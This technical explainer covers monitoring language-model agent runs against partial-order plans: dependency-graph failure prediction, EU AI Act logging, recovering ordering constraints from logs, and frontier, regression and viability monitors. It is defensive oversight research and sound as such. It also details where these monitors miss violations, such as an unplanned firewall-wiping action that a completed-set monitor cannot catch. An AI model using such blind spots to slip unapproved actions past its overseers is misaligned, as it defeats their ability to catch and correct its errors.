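Zhao then tested whether dependency edges help to predict which runs fail. The data came from six public collections with 3,114 runs in total, and every dependency edge was of the observed grade. The baseline was a logistic regression on run size, meaning the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then added four features of the dependency graph. Here are their values for a five-step cloud run whose edges match the plan:

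| Feature | Definition | Cloud run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density | dependency edges per step | 5/5 = 1 |
| Depth | edges in the longest dependency chain, divided by steps | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Blast | largest share of steps that rely directly on one step | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Audit | largest share of steps on which one step relies directly | 2/5 = 0.4 |

A gain over run size could come from the graph's general shape rather than its particular dependencies, so Zhao built a control in which each step depends on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on different ones. In the cloud run, R would still depend on two earlier steps, but perhaps on V and S instead of W and A.

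Each score below is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The last three columns each add the four graph features to run size.

| Collection | Runs | Run size only | Recovered edges | Rewired edges | Full history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tau-bench | 660 | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
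| SWE-agent | 600 | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| SWE-Gym | 376 | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.828 |
| OpenHands | 600 | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| tau2-bench | 278 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Web tasks | 600 | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

The recovered edges improved prediction on the first three collections but not on the others. Before running the control, Zhao registered a prediction that recovered edges would beat rewired ones. After correction for multiple tests, they did not do so on any of the six collections. Zhao also registered a prediction that the recovered edges would beat a simple chain, which links each step to the one before it, by more than 0.02 on most collections. They did so on two.

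The gains over run size are also fragile. On SWE-Gym, full history, which depends only on the number of steps, scored higher than the recovered edges. When Zhao added the reciprocal and logarithm of the number of steps to the baseline, SWE-Gym's gain fell from 0.142 to −0.006. SWE-agent's gain fell from 0.085 to −0.011 when runs of the same task could no longer appear in both the training and the test data. The gain on tau-bench was still 0.028 after both changes, but Zhao could not rule out chance after accounting for which tasks happened to be in the collection.

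Zhao also trained the model on five collections at a time and tested it on the sixth. With run size alone, the model scored below chance on tau-bench (0.436) and SWE-Gym (0.359), where run size was related to failure in the opposite direction from what the model had learned on the other collections. With the dependency features alone, it scored above chance on all six, but two other types of model using the same features scored below chance on some collections. The recovered edges outperformed rewired ones by the widest margin on SWE-Gym, but they did worse than rewired ones there when Zhao removed the other coding collections from training.

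These results are a reason to compare a graph with run length and a rewired copy before crediting its structure with predictive power. They don't show that true dependencies are useless. Rewiring can't change density or audit, so only depth and blast could have revealed a difference. None of the four features records which particular steps an edge connects. Someone checking whether R relied on A needs the edge between them, even if it adds little to a failure score. Nobody knows how often the recovered edges are correct, because no large collection of agent runs has labels for the true dependencies.

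### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging over their lifetime. According to the online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A cloud set-up agent would be covered only if its use counted as high-risk.

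Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. It doesn't mention the order of events, dependencies between them or parallel actions. It requires start and end times only for remote biometric identification systems, and only for each use of the system, not each action within it.

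Whether a plain timestamped list would comply therefore depends on interpretation. The law requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and if the main risk is that one action starts before another has finished, a log that can't show the overlap arguably fails that test. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls are not enough for Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work. It focuses on breakdowns in delegation, oversight and repair, so a log that met its standard might still omit which action depended on which.

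## Recovering ordering constraints from past runs

An overseer without a written plan can try to derive one from a log of successful runs. The simplest method keeps an ordering only if it holds in every run. Suppose the log for the cloud task contains VWSAR and VSAWR. W comes before both S and A in one run and after both in the other, so the method drops those orderings. Both runs start with V, end with R and put S before A, so the method keeps those orderings and recovers the true plan exactly. If the log contains VWSAR and VSWAR instead, W precedes A in both runs. The method then keeps "W before A", which the task doesn't require, and a later run in the order VSAWR would look like a violation.

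This method can find constraints that can't be inferred from identifiers. R uses nothing that A produces, but the method keeps the constraint "A before R" because A precedes R in every correct run. This depends on which runs developers log as successful. If they count a run as successful whenever a server is running at the end, the log will include VSWRA, where R precedes A, and that one run removes the constraint from the recovered plan.

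Using start and finish times reduces the number of runs the method needs but makes it more sensitive to faulty runs. Kourani, Park and van der Aalst (2025), in *Revealing Inherent Concurrency in Event Data*, treat two actions in a run as ordered only if one finished before the other started. They keep an ordering if it appears in at least one run and no run contradicts it, and they count an overlap as a contradiction. One run in which W and S overlap therefore shows that the pair is unordered, whereas a plain list would need two runs. But one faulty run in which R starts before A has finished also deletes a true constraint.

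Poor timestamps cause the opposite error. In a hospital example from Kourani and colleagues, a nurse takes a blood sample and logs it hours later. The patient has an X-ray that evening, but the record gives only the date, which the system stores as midnight. Sorting by timestamp puts the X-ray first, and if staff log every patient this way, the false ordering appears in every run. They fix this by comparing only the days, which leaves the two events unordered.

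### Coverage of unordered pairs

Whether a log can separate habits from requirements depends on how much its runs vary. Li and colleagues measure this with coverage, the share of truly unordered pairs that appear in the log in both orders. The cloud task has two such pairs, W with S and W with A. A log of VWSAR and VSAWR has both pairs in both orders, so its coverage is 1. A log of VWSAR and VSWAR has only W and S in both orders, so its coverage is 0.5. If no run in the log breaks the true plan, the simplest method's only mistakes are false constraints, one for each unordered pair that appears in just one order.

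Language model agents may vary their action order too little for past runs to reveal the ordering constraints, because training can settle a policy into one order. Li and colleagues collected 54 successful runs from several models, seven to ten for each of six cloud tasks. Coverage, the share of action pairs with no required order that appeared in both orders, was 100% across the ten runs of the five-action task but only 12.5% to 53.3% on the other five tasks. The lowest figure comes from nine runs of a web service task with 12 actions.

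Nobody can calculate coverage without knowing the true plan, so Li and colleagues suggest running several different models at temperatures above 0.7, counting the pairs of actions that have appeared in both orders, and stopping when the count levels off. Mixing models makes sense because the constraints depend on the task, not the agent, so runs by any competent agent are evidence about them. The stopping rule is less reliable, because the count may level off before rare orders have appeared. An order that the agents choose in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in the next twenty.

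### Bayesian Partial Order Planning

Li and colleagues designed Bayesian Partial Order Planning (BPOP) for logs with some faulty runs and incomplete coverage. BPOP estimates a probability for each possible constraint, whereas the simplest method only keeps or drops each one.

BPOP represents a plan by giving each action a vector of *K* numbers. Action *i* precedes action *j* when every number in *i*'s vector is larger than the corresponding number in *j*'s, a relation called dominance. With *K* = 2, these vectors encode the cloud plan:

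| Action | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | 5 | 5 |
| W | 4 | 2 |
| S | 3 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 1 |

V dominates all the other actions, and R is dominated by all of them. S dominates A. W has a larger first number than S or A but a smaller second number, so it is unordered with both. One number per action would force all five into a single sequence. For four or more actions, *K* need not exceed half the number of actions, so two numbers per action are enough for any partial order of five actions. Any choice of vectors gives a valid plan without cycles, which makes the space of plans easy to search.

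BPOP starts by assuming that the vectors come from a normal distribution in which the numbers for each action are correlated. A high correlation makes long sequences likely, and a low one makes unordered pairs likely. BPOP then estimates both the correlation and *K* from the log. *Bayesian inference for partial orders from random linear extensions* (Nicholls, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced this assumption in a study of 371 lists of bishops who witnessed royal documents in the eleventh and twelfth centuries. Clerks wrote the names in order of status, and the statisticians wanted to know which bishops outranked which and which pairs had no fixed order.

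#### From a plan to the probability of a run

BPOP then needs the probability of each logged run under a candidate plan, which it calculates one action at a time. If *r* actions remain, the probability that the agent does *a* next is

P(*a*) = (1 − ε) · (1 + *n*_a)^β / Σ_b (1 + *n*_b)^β + ε/*r*

The sum runs over the actions *b* in the frontier, and *n*_a is the number of remaining actions that the plan places after *a*. If *a* is outside the frontier, the first term is zero. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent prefers actions that unlock more work. The error term ε/*r* gives every remaining action a small probability, so a single mistake by the agent or logging fault doesn't rule out an otherwise good plan. Li and colleagues call this formula the frontier-softmax likelihood. They treat it as a convenient approximation and don't claim that agents choose this way.

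After V in the cloud task, one remaining action (R) must follow W, and two (A and R) must follow S. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, S has probability 0.99 · 3/5 + 0.01/4 ≈ 0.60, and W has probability of about 0.40. A and R each have probability 0.0025. The probability of the run is the product of the probabilities of its five steps.

The same arithmetic shows how BPOP would handle a doubtful constraint. Suppose a stricter plan adds "W before A" to the true plan, and the log contains five runs of VWSAR and five of VSWAR. Both plans permit all ten runs, but the stricter plan permits fewer other orders. It therefore gives the observed orders more probability, and the whole log is about 39 times as probable under it. If the agents then produce one run of VSAWR, that run can only be a slip under the stricter plan. It is about 180 times as probable under the true plan, which outweighs the ten earlier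 runs. Until such a run appears, each new run makes the false constraint look more certain, so a Bayesian method is no better than the simplest one at recognising a habit that the agents never break.

#### Sampling plans and choosing a threshold

There are too many possible plans to compare them all, so BPOP samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a set of vectors and proposes random changes one at a time, usually to one action's vector or to *K* and less often to β or the correlation. After each proposal, it works out the new plan and compares how well the old and new versions account for the log, given the starting assumptions. It always accepts a better version and sometimes accepts a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first good plan it finds.

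Li and colleagues ran a million of these steps and discarded the first half, during which the sampler may still be far from plausible plans. They estimated the probability that *i* must precede *j* as the share of the remaining samples with that constraint. BPOP accepts the constraint if this probability reaches a threshold α, which is 1/3 by default. Any two actions have three possible relations (*i* first, *j* first or unordered), so a constraint would have probability 1/3 if all three were equally likely.

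### How well it recovers known plans

Li and colleagues tested BPOP on the six cloud tasks, which have 5 to 12 actions, and on two scientific workflows with 22 and 41 tasks. Cloud architects drew up the true plans for the cloud tasks, and the workflows already included theirs. Because the real runs covered few pairs, the tests at higher coverage added orders sampled from the true plans.

The main score is edge F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recovered constraints that are true) and recall (the share of true constraints recovered). At full coverage and ε = 0.01, BPOP averaged 0.95 over the six cloud tasks, against 0.60 for the Heuristics Miner, the best of the older methods in the comparison. At 0.95 coverage, BPOP and the Heuristics Miner scored 0.91 and 0.43 on the 22-task workflow, and 0.79 and 0.38 on the 41-task workflow.

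Two of the paper's tables show how BPOP's score on the cloud tasks depends on coverage, but they disagree about the level:

| Coverage | Edge F1 in the execution experiment | Edge F1 in the test of noise settings (ε = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.329 | 0.571 |
| 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.553 |
| 0.8 | 0.413 | 0.645 |
| 0.9 | 0.872 | 0.945 |
| 1.0 | 0.857 | 0.946 |

Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both columns jump between 0.8 and 0.9, and the real runs didn't reach the top row's 0.6 on five of the six tasks. An overseer with nine real runs of a 12-action task should therefore expect much less than 0.95.

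The comparison also omits the simplest method, which keeps only the orderings that hold in every run. With full coverage and no faulty runs in the log, this method would recover the true plan exactly and score 1.0, so BPOP could only do better on logs with errors or gaps. In the 41-task workflow, 28 of the 576 unordered pairs appeared in only one order, and the simplest method would have turned all 28 into false constraints. BPOP's plan had 20 false edges and missed 4 of the 48 true ones. The two counts of false constraints aren't directly comparable, since one false edge can imply several false orderings, so BPOP's advantage over the simplest method is unproven.

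Edge F1 can also count a constraint as missing when the recovered plan still enforces it, because the metric includes only constraints that don't follow from others. Suppose a method adds "W before A" to the true cloud plan. "W before R" now follows from "W before A" and "A before R", so it is no longer counted. The result is one false constraint and one missing one, for an F1 of 0.8, although the recovered plan still requires W before R. Some of the "missed" constraints in these results may be harmless in the same way.

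#### Running time

BPOP is slow, but it only needs to run once per task unless the procedure changes. Li and colleagues report that a million steps take about nine minutes on a cloud task, although their total of 5.3 hours for 120 runs on eight parallel workers works out to 21 minutes per run. The 22-task workflow took between 1.6 and 1.9 hours, and the 41-task one between 2.4 and 4.6 hours. The two older process discovery methods in the comparison finish in seconds.

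#### Evidence from human tasks

Videos of people doing everyday tasks offer a test with more natural variation. *Task Graph Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Procedural Activity Understanding in Egocentric Videos* (Seminara, Farinella and Furnari, 2025) uses gradient descent to learn a weight for each possible precondition. Like BPOP, the method assumes that the next step depends on which steps are complete, not on their order.

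It achieved F1 scores of 87.8 and 91.0 out of 100 on two collections of cooking videos whose participants had followed orders sampled from the true plans. It scored 72.3 on a third collection, for which ten annotators had worked out the preconditions without seeing the videos. The tasks also differ, so the participants' natural behavior in the third collection may explain only part of the drop. Recall was slightly higher than precision on all three collections, which Seminara and colleagues attribute to people favoring the most common orders. They also asked a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, to write the plan from the names of the steps alone. It scored 58.7 on the third collection, higher than any of the earlier methods that learned from the recorded sequences. The meanings of the steps therefore also provide evidence about ordering constraints, and unlike a log, this evidence doesn't depend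 on anyone's habits.

### Why majority voting and process discovery fail

Majority voting adds a constraint when one order of a pair appears in more than half of the runs. Suppose the log contains each of the three cloud linearizations once. S precedes W in two of the three runs, and W precedes A in two of the three. The vote adds both constraints, leaving VSWAR as the only permitted order, so the recovered plan rejects two of the three runs that produced it. Collecting more runs doesn't fix this, because any lasting imbalance between two permitted orders becomes a constraint.

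The other two methods come from process discovery, which derives a model of a business process from its event log. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) applies process discovery to language model agents to show developers where the agents' behavior varies.

The Heuristics Miner counts how often one action comes immediately after another. As *Event Stream-Based Process Discovery using Abstract Representations* (2017) explains, its measure of whether *b* depends on *a* is

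(|*a* > *b*| − |*b* > *a*|) / (|*a* > *b*| + |*b* > *a*| + 1)

where |*a* > *b*| is the number of times *b* directly follows *a*. Take ten runs of VWSAR and ten of VSAWR, the two orders from which the simplest method recovers the plan exactly. S directly follows W ten times, and W never directly follows S, because A always comes between them. The measure for W before S is therefore 10/11 ≈ 0.91. S before A gets 0.95 and A before W gets 0.91, which makes a cycle in which each of the three actions has to wait for another. Li and colleagues break cycles by removing the weakest link. Here that means dropping either "W before S" or "A before W", and each choice leaves a single permitted order and rejects half of the log.

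The Inductive Miner errs in the opposite direction. It looks for a way to split the actions into groups that run in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or in a loop, then repeats the process inside each group. Given all three cloud linearizations, it correctly finds V, then a block in which W runs in parallel with the sequence S, A, then R. But some plans don't divide into nested blocks. For example, the actions after V couldn't be divided this way if R needed W and S but not A, while A still needed only S.

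When the Inductive Miner cannot split a log cleanly, it uses a more general model. *Using Meta-learning to Recommend Process Discovery Methods* (2021) notes that the miner's models can replay the complete log but may be too loose. *An Integrated Framework for Process Discovery Algorithm Evaluation* (2018) shows one that lets a block of actions occur in any order, any number of times. Newer variants, such as those in *Unlocking Non-Block-Structured Decisions* (2025) and *Inductive Process Discovery from Partially Ordered Event Data* (2026), can also split a log into a partial order, but Li and colleagues tested an older version that can't.

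Tool arguments can help recover ordering constraints where order alone is ambiguous. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) compared several methods on 3,350 travel-planning dialogues. A Heuristics Miner-style measure scored an F1 of 0.712, while a rule that followed values from one call to the next scored 0.936. The comparison is uneven because only the rule had access to the arguments. The correct answers also included only data dependencies, so a constraint without one, such as "A before R", would have counted as an error.

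### What a wrong constraint costs a monitor

A false constraint makes the overseer flag correct runs, and a missing one lets violations through. Suppose an agent does the cloud task 1,000 times, choosing evenly from the frontier, except that in ten runs it starts the server before authorising the group. If the recovered plan includes the false constraint "W before A", the overseer flags about a quarter of the 990 correct runs, and reviewers have to sort through about 250 false alarms along with the ten real ones. The overseer misses all ten violations if the plan lacks "A before R".

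The number of false alarms depends on how often the agent chooses each order. If it chose W straight after V in 99% of runs, the same false constraint would cause only about five false alarms in 1,000 runs. The error would be hard to notice until a new version of the agent came to prefer a different order, when false alarms would become more frequent.

Li and colleagues report a figure that translates directly into false alarms. They call it feasibility, the share of the successful runs in the log that the recovered plan permits. Here it is for the cloud tasks:

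| Method | Coverage 0.6 | Coverage 0.8 | Coverage 1.0 | Successful runs flagged at full coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BPOP | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 15% |
| Bayesian queue-jump | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 24% |
| Majority voting | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 78% |
| Heuristics Miner | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 81% |
| Inductive Miner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Queue-jump, the method of Nicholls and colleagues, treats all permitted orders as equally likely and is too slow for large plans. Even at full coverage, BPOP's plans would flag about one in seven of the successful runs they came from. The Inductive Miner's plans would flag none of them, but they permit almost everything, so they would also miss most violations.

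A feasibility of 0.85 is less of a problem for Li and colleagues' intended use. Their program carries out the recovered plan itself, so it can always pick an order that satisfies every constraint, including the false ones. An extra constraint then only reduces parallelism, and they describe such errors as safe. A missing constraint can make the program act too early. In one test, it tried to authorise a security group that didn't exist, and the provider returned an error. With a monitor, the agent picks the order, so extra constraints lead to false alarms. Missing constraints also become harder to notice, since a violation that the monitor passes may produce no error.

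The right threshold therefore depends on how bad a missed violation is relative to a false alarm in a given use. Suppose a run breaks a recovered constraint that is genuine with probability π. An alarm is worthwhile if π times the harm of a missed violation exceeds (1 − π) times the harm of a false alarm. The default threshold of 1/3 is right when a missed violation is twice as bad as a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold should be 1/2.

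A higher threshold also discards real constraints. When Li and colleagues raised it from 1/3 to 1/2, BPOP's average edge F1 on the cloud tasks fell from 0.747 to 0.514, because many true constraints had probabilities between 0.3 and 0.4. They suggest enforcing high-confidence constraints strictly and treating the rest as advisory. A monitor could likewise stop the agent when it breaks a near-certain constraint and only record the violation when the constraint is doubtful. But the probabilities depend on the quality of the log, and an order that past runs always followed out of habit can get a high probability even if the task doesn't require it.

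### What past runs cannot reveal

BPOP learns only from successful runs, so it does not use failed calls, which can show directly that an order matters. If an order never appears in a log of successes, it may have failed or it may never have been tried.

BPOP also does not account for the state of the world. If the network already exists, the agent can correctly skip V, and if a group has no rules yet, wiping its rules is harmless even at a point where it would otherwise be a mistake. A constraint that holds only in some states will look either universal or absent, depending on which states the log includes. For the same reason, Li and colleagues limit the method to procedures with stable dependencies. If the cloud provider changed its interface so that servers could start without a subnet, the old log would still support a constraint that no longer existed.

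The same difficulty arises when an agent can choose between methods as when it can choose an order. El Yadouni and Li studied three runs in which an agent requested money through the payment app Venmo. In two runs the agent found the recipient in the app's friend list, and in the third it used the phone's contacts. They first concluded that the workflow needed both routes. When they executed each route separately, the phone's contacts worked in all three cases. They could learn this only by experiment, because the runs recorded just the route the agent took.

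## Following a run against the plan as it happens

Once the overseer has a plan, the simplest monitor raises an alarm if the agent starts an action outside the frontier. For each action, it keeps a count of the required predecessors that haven't finished. In the cloud task, these counts start at 0 for V, 1 for W, S and A, and 2 for R. The frontier contains the unfinished actions whose count is 0. When an action finishes, the monitor adds it to the completed set and subtracts one from the count of each action that directly depends on it.

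| Run | Action | Frontier before the action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V, W, S, A, R | V | V | accepted |
| | W | W, S | accepted |
| | S | S | accepted |
| | A | A | accepted |
| | R | R | accepted |
| V, A | V | V | accepted |
| | A | W, S | alarm, because S has not finished |

Over a whole run, the monitor does one update per action and one per ordering constraint, so this check takes little computation even for large plans. The monitor should check an action when it starts and update the counts only when it finishes successfully. This catches a run in which R starts before A has finished, because R's count is still 1 when R starts.

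### Repeated, extra and missing actions

Agents often retry a failed call. If W fails and the agent tries it again, the monitor accepts the second attempt because W never left the frontier. A second W after a successful one triggers an alarm. The repeated call may be harmless, or it may be a mistake that leaves the account with a subnet nobody asked for.

Extra actions are harder to handle. An agent may list the existing networks before it creates one, and a monitor that flags every call outside the plan would raise a false alarm. Ignoring calls that only read information fixes that. Ignoring all extra actions would be dangerous, because one of them could be X, which wipes a group's firewall rules. In the runs V, S, A, X, W, R and V, S, X, A, W, R, the five planned actions occur in the same permitted order, but only the first run starts the server with an unauthorised group. A monitor that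 tracks only the completed set can't distinguish these runs unless someone adds X and its constraints to the plan.

During a run, the monitor raises an alarm about a missing action only when the agent tries another action that depends on it. If the agent never creates the security group, for example, the alarm comes when it tries A or R. If the agent stops after V, W, S and A, every action it took was in the frontier, and the omission shows only because R is still in the frontier when the run ends. The monitor therefore needs a signal that the run has ended, or a deadline for the run.

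The monitor also has to keep tracking the run correctly after an alarm. Suppose the agent does V, S, W, R, A, and the provider lets the server start early. The monitor flags R. If it then leaves R out of the completed set, it will also report R as missing at the end, producing two alerts for one mistake. The monitor can avoid this by adding R to the set once the call succeeds.

*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes such cascades as a common problem when events increasingly diverge from a plan. Wilkins and colleagues built monitoring assistants for army units with hundreds of people, robots and vehicles, and for small teams of unmanned vehicles, all working from partially ordered tasks. The assistants estimated how valuable each alert would be to the person in charge and held back those of low value. Domain experts judged fewer than 10%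 of the alerts unwanted. For comparison, the paper cites a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false.

### From the history of a run to the state of the world

The frontier monitor tracks only the agent's actions, so it misses changes made by anyone else. If a colleague has already created the network and the security group, the agent can correctly do W, A, R, but the monitor will flag W because V never ran. If a colleague deletes the subnet just before the agent does R, the monitor will wrongly accept R. To avoid both errors, the overseer has to check the state of the world.

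Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila (2020) explain in *Computing Policy's Regression Expectations in Probabilistic Domains* why a monitor should check more than the next action's preconditions but less than the whole state. A monitor that checked only those preconditions would let the agent authorise the group even though the subnet, which R will need, has disappeared. One that compared the whole state with the predicted state would raise an alarm over any unrelated change, such as a colleague's new network.

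The overseer needs exactly those facts on which the rest of the plan depends, and regression computes them. Let ψ be a set of facts that must hold after action *a*. The regression of ψ through *a* is the weakest condition that must hold before *a* so that the agent can take *a* and ψ holds afterwards:

Regr(ψ, *a*) = (ψ \ ADD(*a*)) ∪ PRE(*a*), provided that DEL(*a*) ∩ ψ = ∅

Regressing ψ through *a* removes the facts that *a* supplies and adds *a*'s preconditions. If *a* deletes a fact in ψ, the regression is undefined, because no condition that holds before *a* can make ψ hold after it. Muise and colleagues' printed definition also requires every fact in ADD(*a*) to be in ψ. This looks like a mistake, since it would rule out any action with an unused effect, and one of their test domains contains such actions. The version above follows the standard rule for single facts in *Monitoring Plan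 Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007).

For the cloud task, suppose the account has a limit on networks, so V needs a free slot and uses it up:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | free slot | network | free slot |
| W | network | subnet | nothing |
| S | network | group | nothing |
| A | group | authorised group | nothing |
| R | subnet, authorised group | server | nothing |

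The goal of the script VWSAR is a running server. Regressing this goal through the last step, R, gives the condition {subnet, authorised group}. Continuing backwards, regressing through A gives {subnet, group}, through S {subnet, network}, through W {network}, and through V {free slot}. If the condition for a step holds, the script will work from that step onwards.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes PLANEX, a program that used this idea to carry out plans on a mobile robot in an environment of seven rooms and eight doors. After each action, PLANEX checked the stored conditions starting from the goal and resumed the plan at the first one that held. This let it skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. It called the planner only when no condition held. Fritz and McIlraith later restated the method in terms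 of regression and proved that it continues a plan exactly when some remaining part of the plan still works.

Suppose a colleague deletes the subnet after the agent has done V, W, S and A. Of the script's conditions, only {network} still holds, so the method resumes at W. Once the subnet is back, {subnet, authorised group} holds again, and the method moves to R without repeating S or A.

A plan can also remain valid after a change makes another plan better. Fritz and McIlraith mainly wanted to detect when this happens to robot football players, which observe the field ten times a second. With each step of the plan, they stored how good the alternatives were predicted to be. Rechecking these predictions after a change was on average about a hundred times faster than planning again.

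Regression through a script still limits the overseer to one order of actions. After V, only {network} holds, and the script's next step is W. If the agent does S instead, a monitor built on these conditions raises a false alarm.

### Watching causal links

Early monitors for partial-order plans worked with causal links. A link is active from when its first action finishes until its second starts, and its fact must stay true throughout. After V, S and A, the active links are V to W, which requires the network to exist, and A to R, which requires the group to be authorised. If the agent now does X, it removes the authorisation while the link from A to R is active, and the monitor raises an alarm immediately. A monitor that checked R's preconditions only when R was about to start would find the problem later.

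Several planning systems used links or related records. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes how SIPE watched for broken links and tried to repair the plan. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring* (Ambros-Ingerson and Steel, 1988) describes IPEM, which based planning and execution decisions on the same partial plan, so it could replan locally when something unexpected happened. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a system that monitored the facts behind the planner's decisions so far, so it did not have to sense everything that might change.

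Even a short list of facts can take a lot of time or money to monitor if every check is a slow sensor reading or a paid query. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) treats each check as a decision that weighs that time or money against the value of the information. Solving this decision problem exactly for all preconditions together is very hard, and plans with three steps and three preconditions were already difficult for the algorithms of the time. Solving it for one precondition at a time and combining the answers made plans with hundreds of steps feasible.

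A link specifies one supplier for each fact, which doesn't fit plans with an open order well. If two actions can both supply a fact, the order the agent picks determines which one supplies it last before it is needed. Pike, the system in Levine's *Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems* (2012), therefore works out sets of candidate links before the run and monitors those.

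A broken link also doesn't always mean that the plan has failed. After X, the agent can authorise the group again and continue. According to Muise and colleagues, SIPE and the Prodigy planner of Veloso and colleagues check whether the rest of the plan is still valid, and if it isn't, they repair it or replan rather than look for another point in the same plan from which the agent could continue.

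### When a partial-order plan is still viable

Muise and colleagues call a partial-order plan viable in a state if at least one of its linearizations has a remaining part that can run from that state and reach the goal. This asks much less than validity at planning time, when every linearization has to work. A monitor could test viability by regressing the goal through each linearization in turn, but most linearizations share their endings, so Muise and colleagues regress through the plan itself:

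1. Start with the goal and the complete plan.
2. Choose an action that has no successors in the plan, regress the condition through it, and remove it from the plan.
3. Do this for every possible choice, merge identical results, and repeat until no actions are left.

In the cloud task the only action without a successor is R. Once it is gone, both A and W qualify. Regressing {subnet, authorised group} through A gives {subnet, group}, and regressing it through W gives {network, authorised group}. Going through both, in either order, gives {network, group}, so those two results merge. The full set is:

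| Actions left to do | Condition | Next action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | server | stop |
| R | subnet, authorised group | R |
| A, R | subnet, group | A |
| W, R | network, authorised group | W |
| W, A, R | network, group | W or A |
| S, A, R | network, subnet | S |
| W, S, A, R | network | W or S |
| all five | free slot | V |

Each of the eight possible completed sets has its own condition. Muise and colleagues prove that the plan is viable if and only if at least one condition holds. They store each condition with its next action in a condition-action list, sorted by the length of the remaining plan, shortest first. If several conditions hold, the agent therefore takes the action that leaves it closest to the goal.

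The list was designed to help an agent choose its own actions, but an overseer can also use it to check another agent's choices. The overseer finds the conditions that hold, selects those with the fewest actions left, and accepts any of the next actions listed for them. In an undisturbed run of the cloud task, this check gives the same results as the frontier.

It also gets the difficult cases right. If a colleague has already created the network and the group, {network, group} holds at the start, and the overseer accepts W or A. In the run V, S, A, X, W, R, the wipe returns the state to {network, group}. After W, the best condition that holds is {subnet, group}, which leads to A, so the overseer flags R.

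The overseer has to make this check before each action, because the state afterwards may not show the mistake. If the agent starts the server before authorising the group and the provider allows it, the server runs and the goal condition holds. The state doesn't record the order of the actions that produced it, so the overseer needs a rule about the trace to catch the mistake afterwards.

### From a list to a decision diagram

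Checking a long list of conditions in every new state takes time, so Muise and colleagues compile the list into a decision diagram. Each path through the diagram tests whether facts are true, one at a time, and ends in an action, or in "no action" if the plan isn't viable. All paths test facts in the same order but skip those that wouldn't change the result.

To build it, the program starts with the last entry of the list, here "if there is a free slot, do V". It then works towards the top of the list, wrapping each entry around the diagram so far: if this condition holds, take this action, otherwise use the old diagram. Entries near the goal go on last and therefore take priority. For the cloud task, if the program chooses W whenever the list allows two actions, the diagram has these paths (a dash marks a question it skips):

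| Subnet? | Authorised group? | Group? | Network? | Free slot? | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | – | – | – | R |
| yes | no | yes | – | – | A |
| yes | no | no | yes | – | S |
| yes | no | no | no | yes | V |
| yes | no | no | no | no | none |
| no | – | – | yes | – | W |
| no | – | – | no | yes | V |
| no | – | – | no | no | none |

After V and S, the diagram leads to W in two questions. A would be just as good there, so an overseer who insisted on W would again be enforcing a script. For oversight, each path should end in the set of all acceptable actions, which here is W and A.

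### How much the open order adds

Muise and colleagues tested their method on five domains from the International Planning Competition, measuring how long it took to find an action in each of 500 random states per problem. Finding an action with the diagram was 2 to 17 times faster than checking the conditions one by one, with an average of 6. Both programs used the same single linearization, so the speedup comes from the diagram rather than the open order. The time saved was sometimes only milliseconds.

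Leaving the order open can increase coverage, the number of states in which the method can identify an action. The partial-order plans covered between 1 and 2.5 times as many states as a single sequence. These counts include states that could never occur, so they are only a rough guide.

In the cloud task, the ratio is 1 if the sequence is VWSAR. The task's six facts have 2^6 = 64 combinations, and the full list and the script's conditions each cover 59 of them, counting those where the server is already running. The extra orders cover no additional states because the script can nearly always go back to an early step and work forwards from there. An overseer still needs the extra orders, because one that checked only the script's conditions would flag an agent that did S right after V.

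The competition domains also impose many ordering constraints, which limits what flexibility can add. Muise and colleagues obtained their partial-order plans by taking a finished sequence and removing the constraints it didn't need. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) compares strategies for loosening plans in this way and labels each ordering with the reason for it. Such labels would help someone reviewing an alarm see why the broken constraint was needed.

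To show where flexibility helps, Muise and colleagues built three domains. In one, *k* actions can run in any order. Each has one precondition, true at the start, and adds one fact that the goal needs. The plan is viable if, for every action, the precondition or the effect holds, or both. That allows 3 of the 4 combinations per action, or 3^*k* states. A fixed sequence is viable only if it has a point where the effects of all earlier actions and the preconditions of all later ones hold, which is true in (*k* + 2) · 2^(*k*−1) states. The ratio of the first count to the second is 1.35 for three actions, 9.6 for ten and about 52 for fifteen, in line with the exponential growth that Muise and colleagues measured up to *k* = 10.

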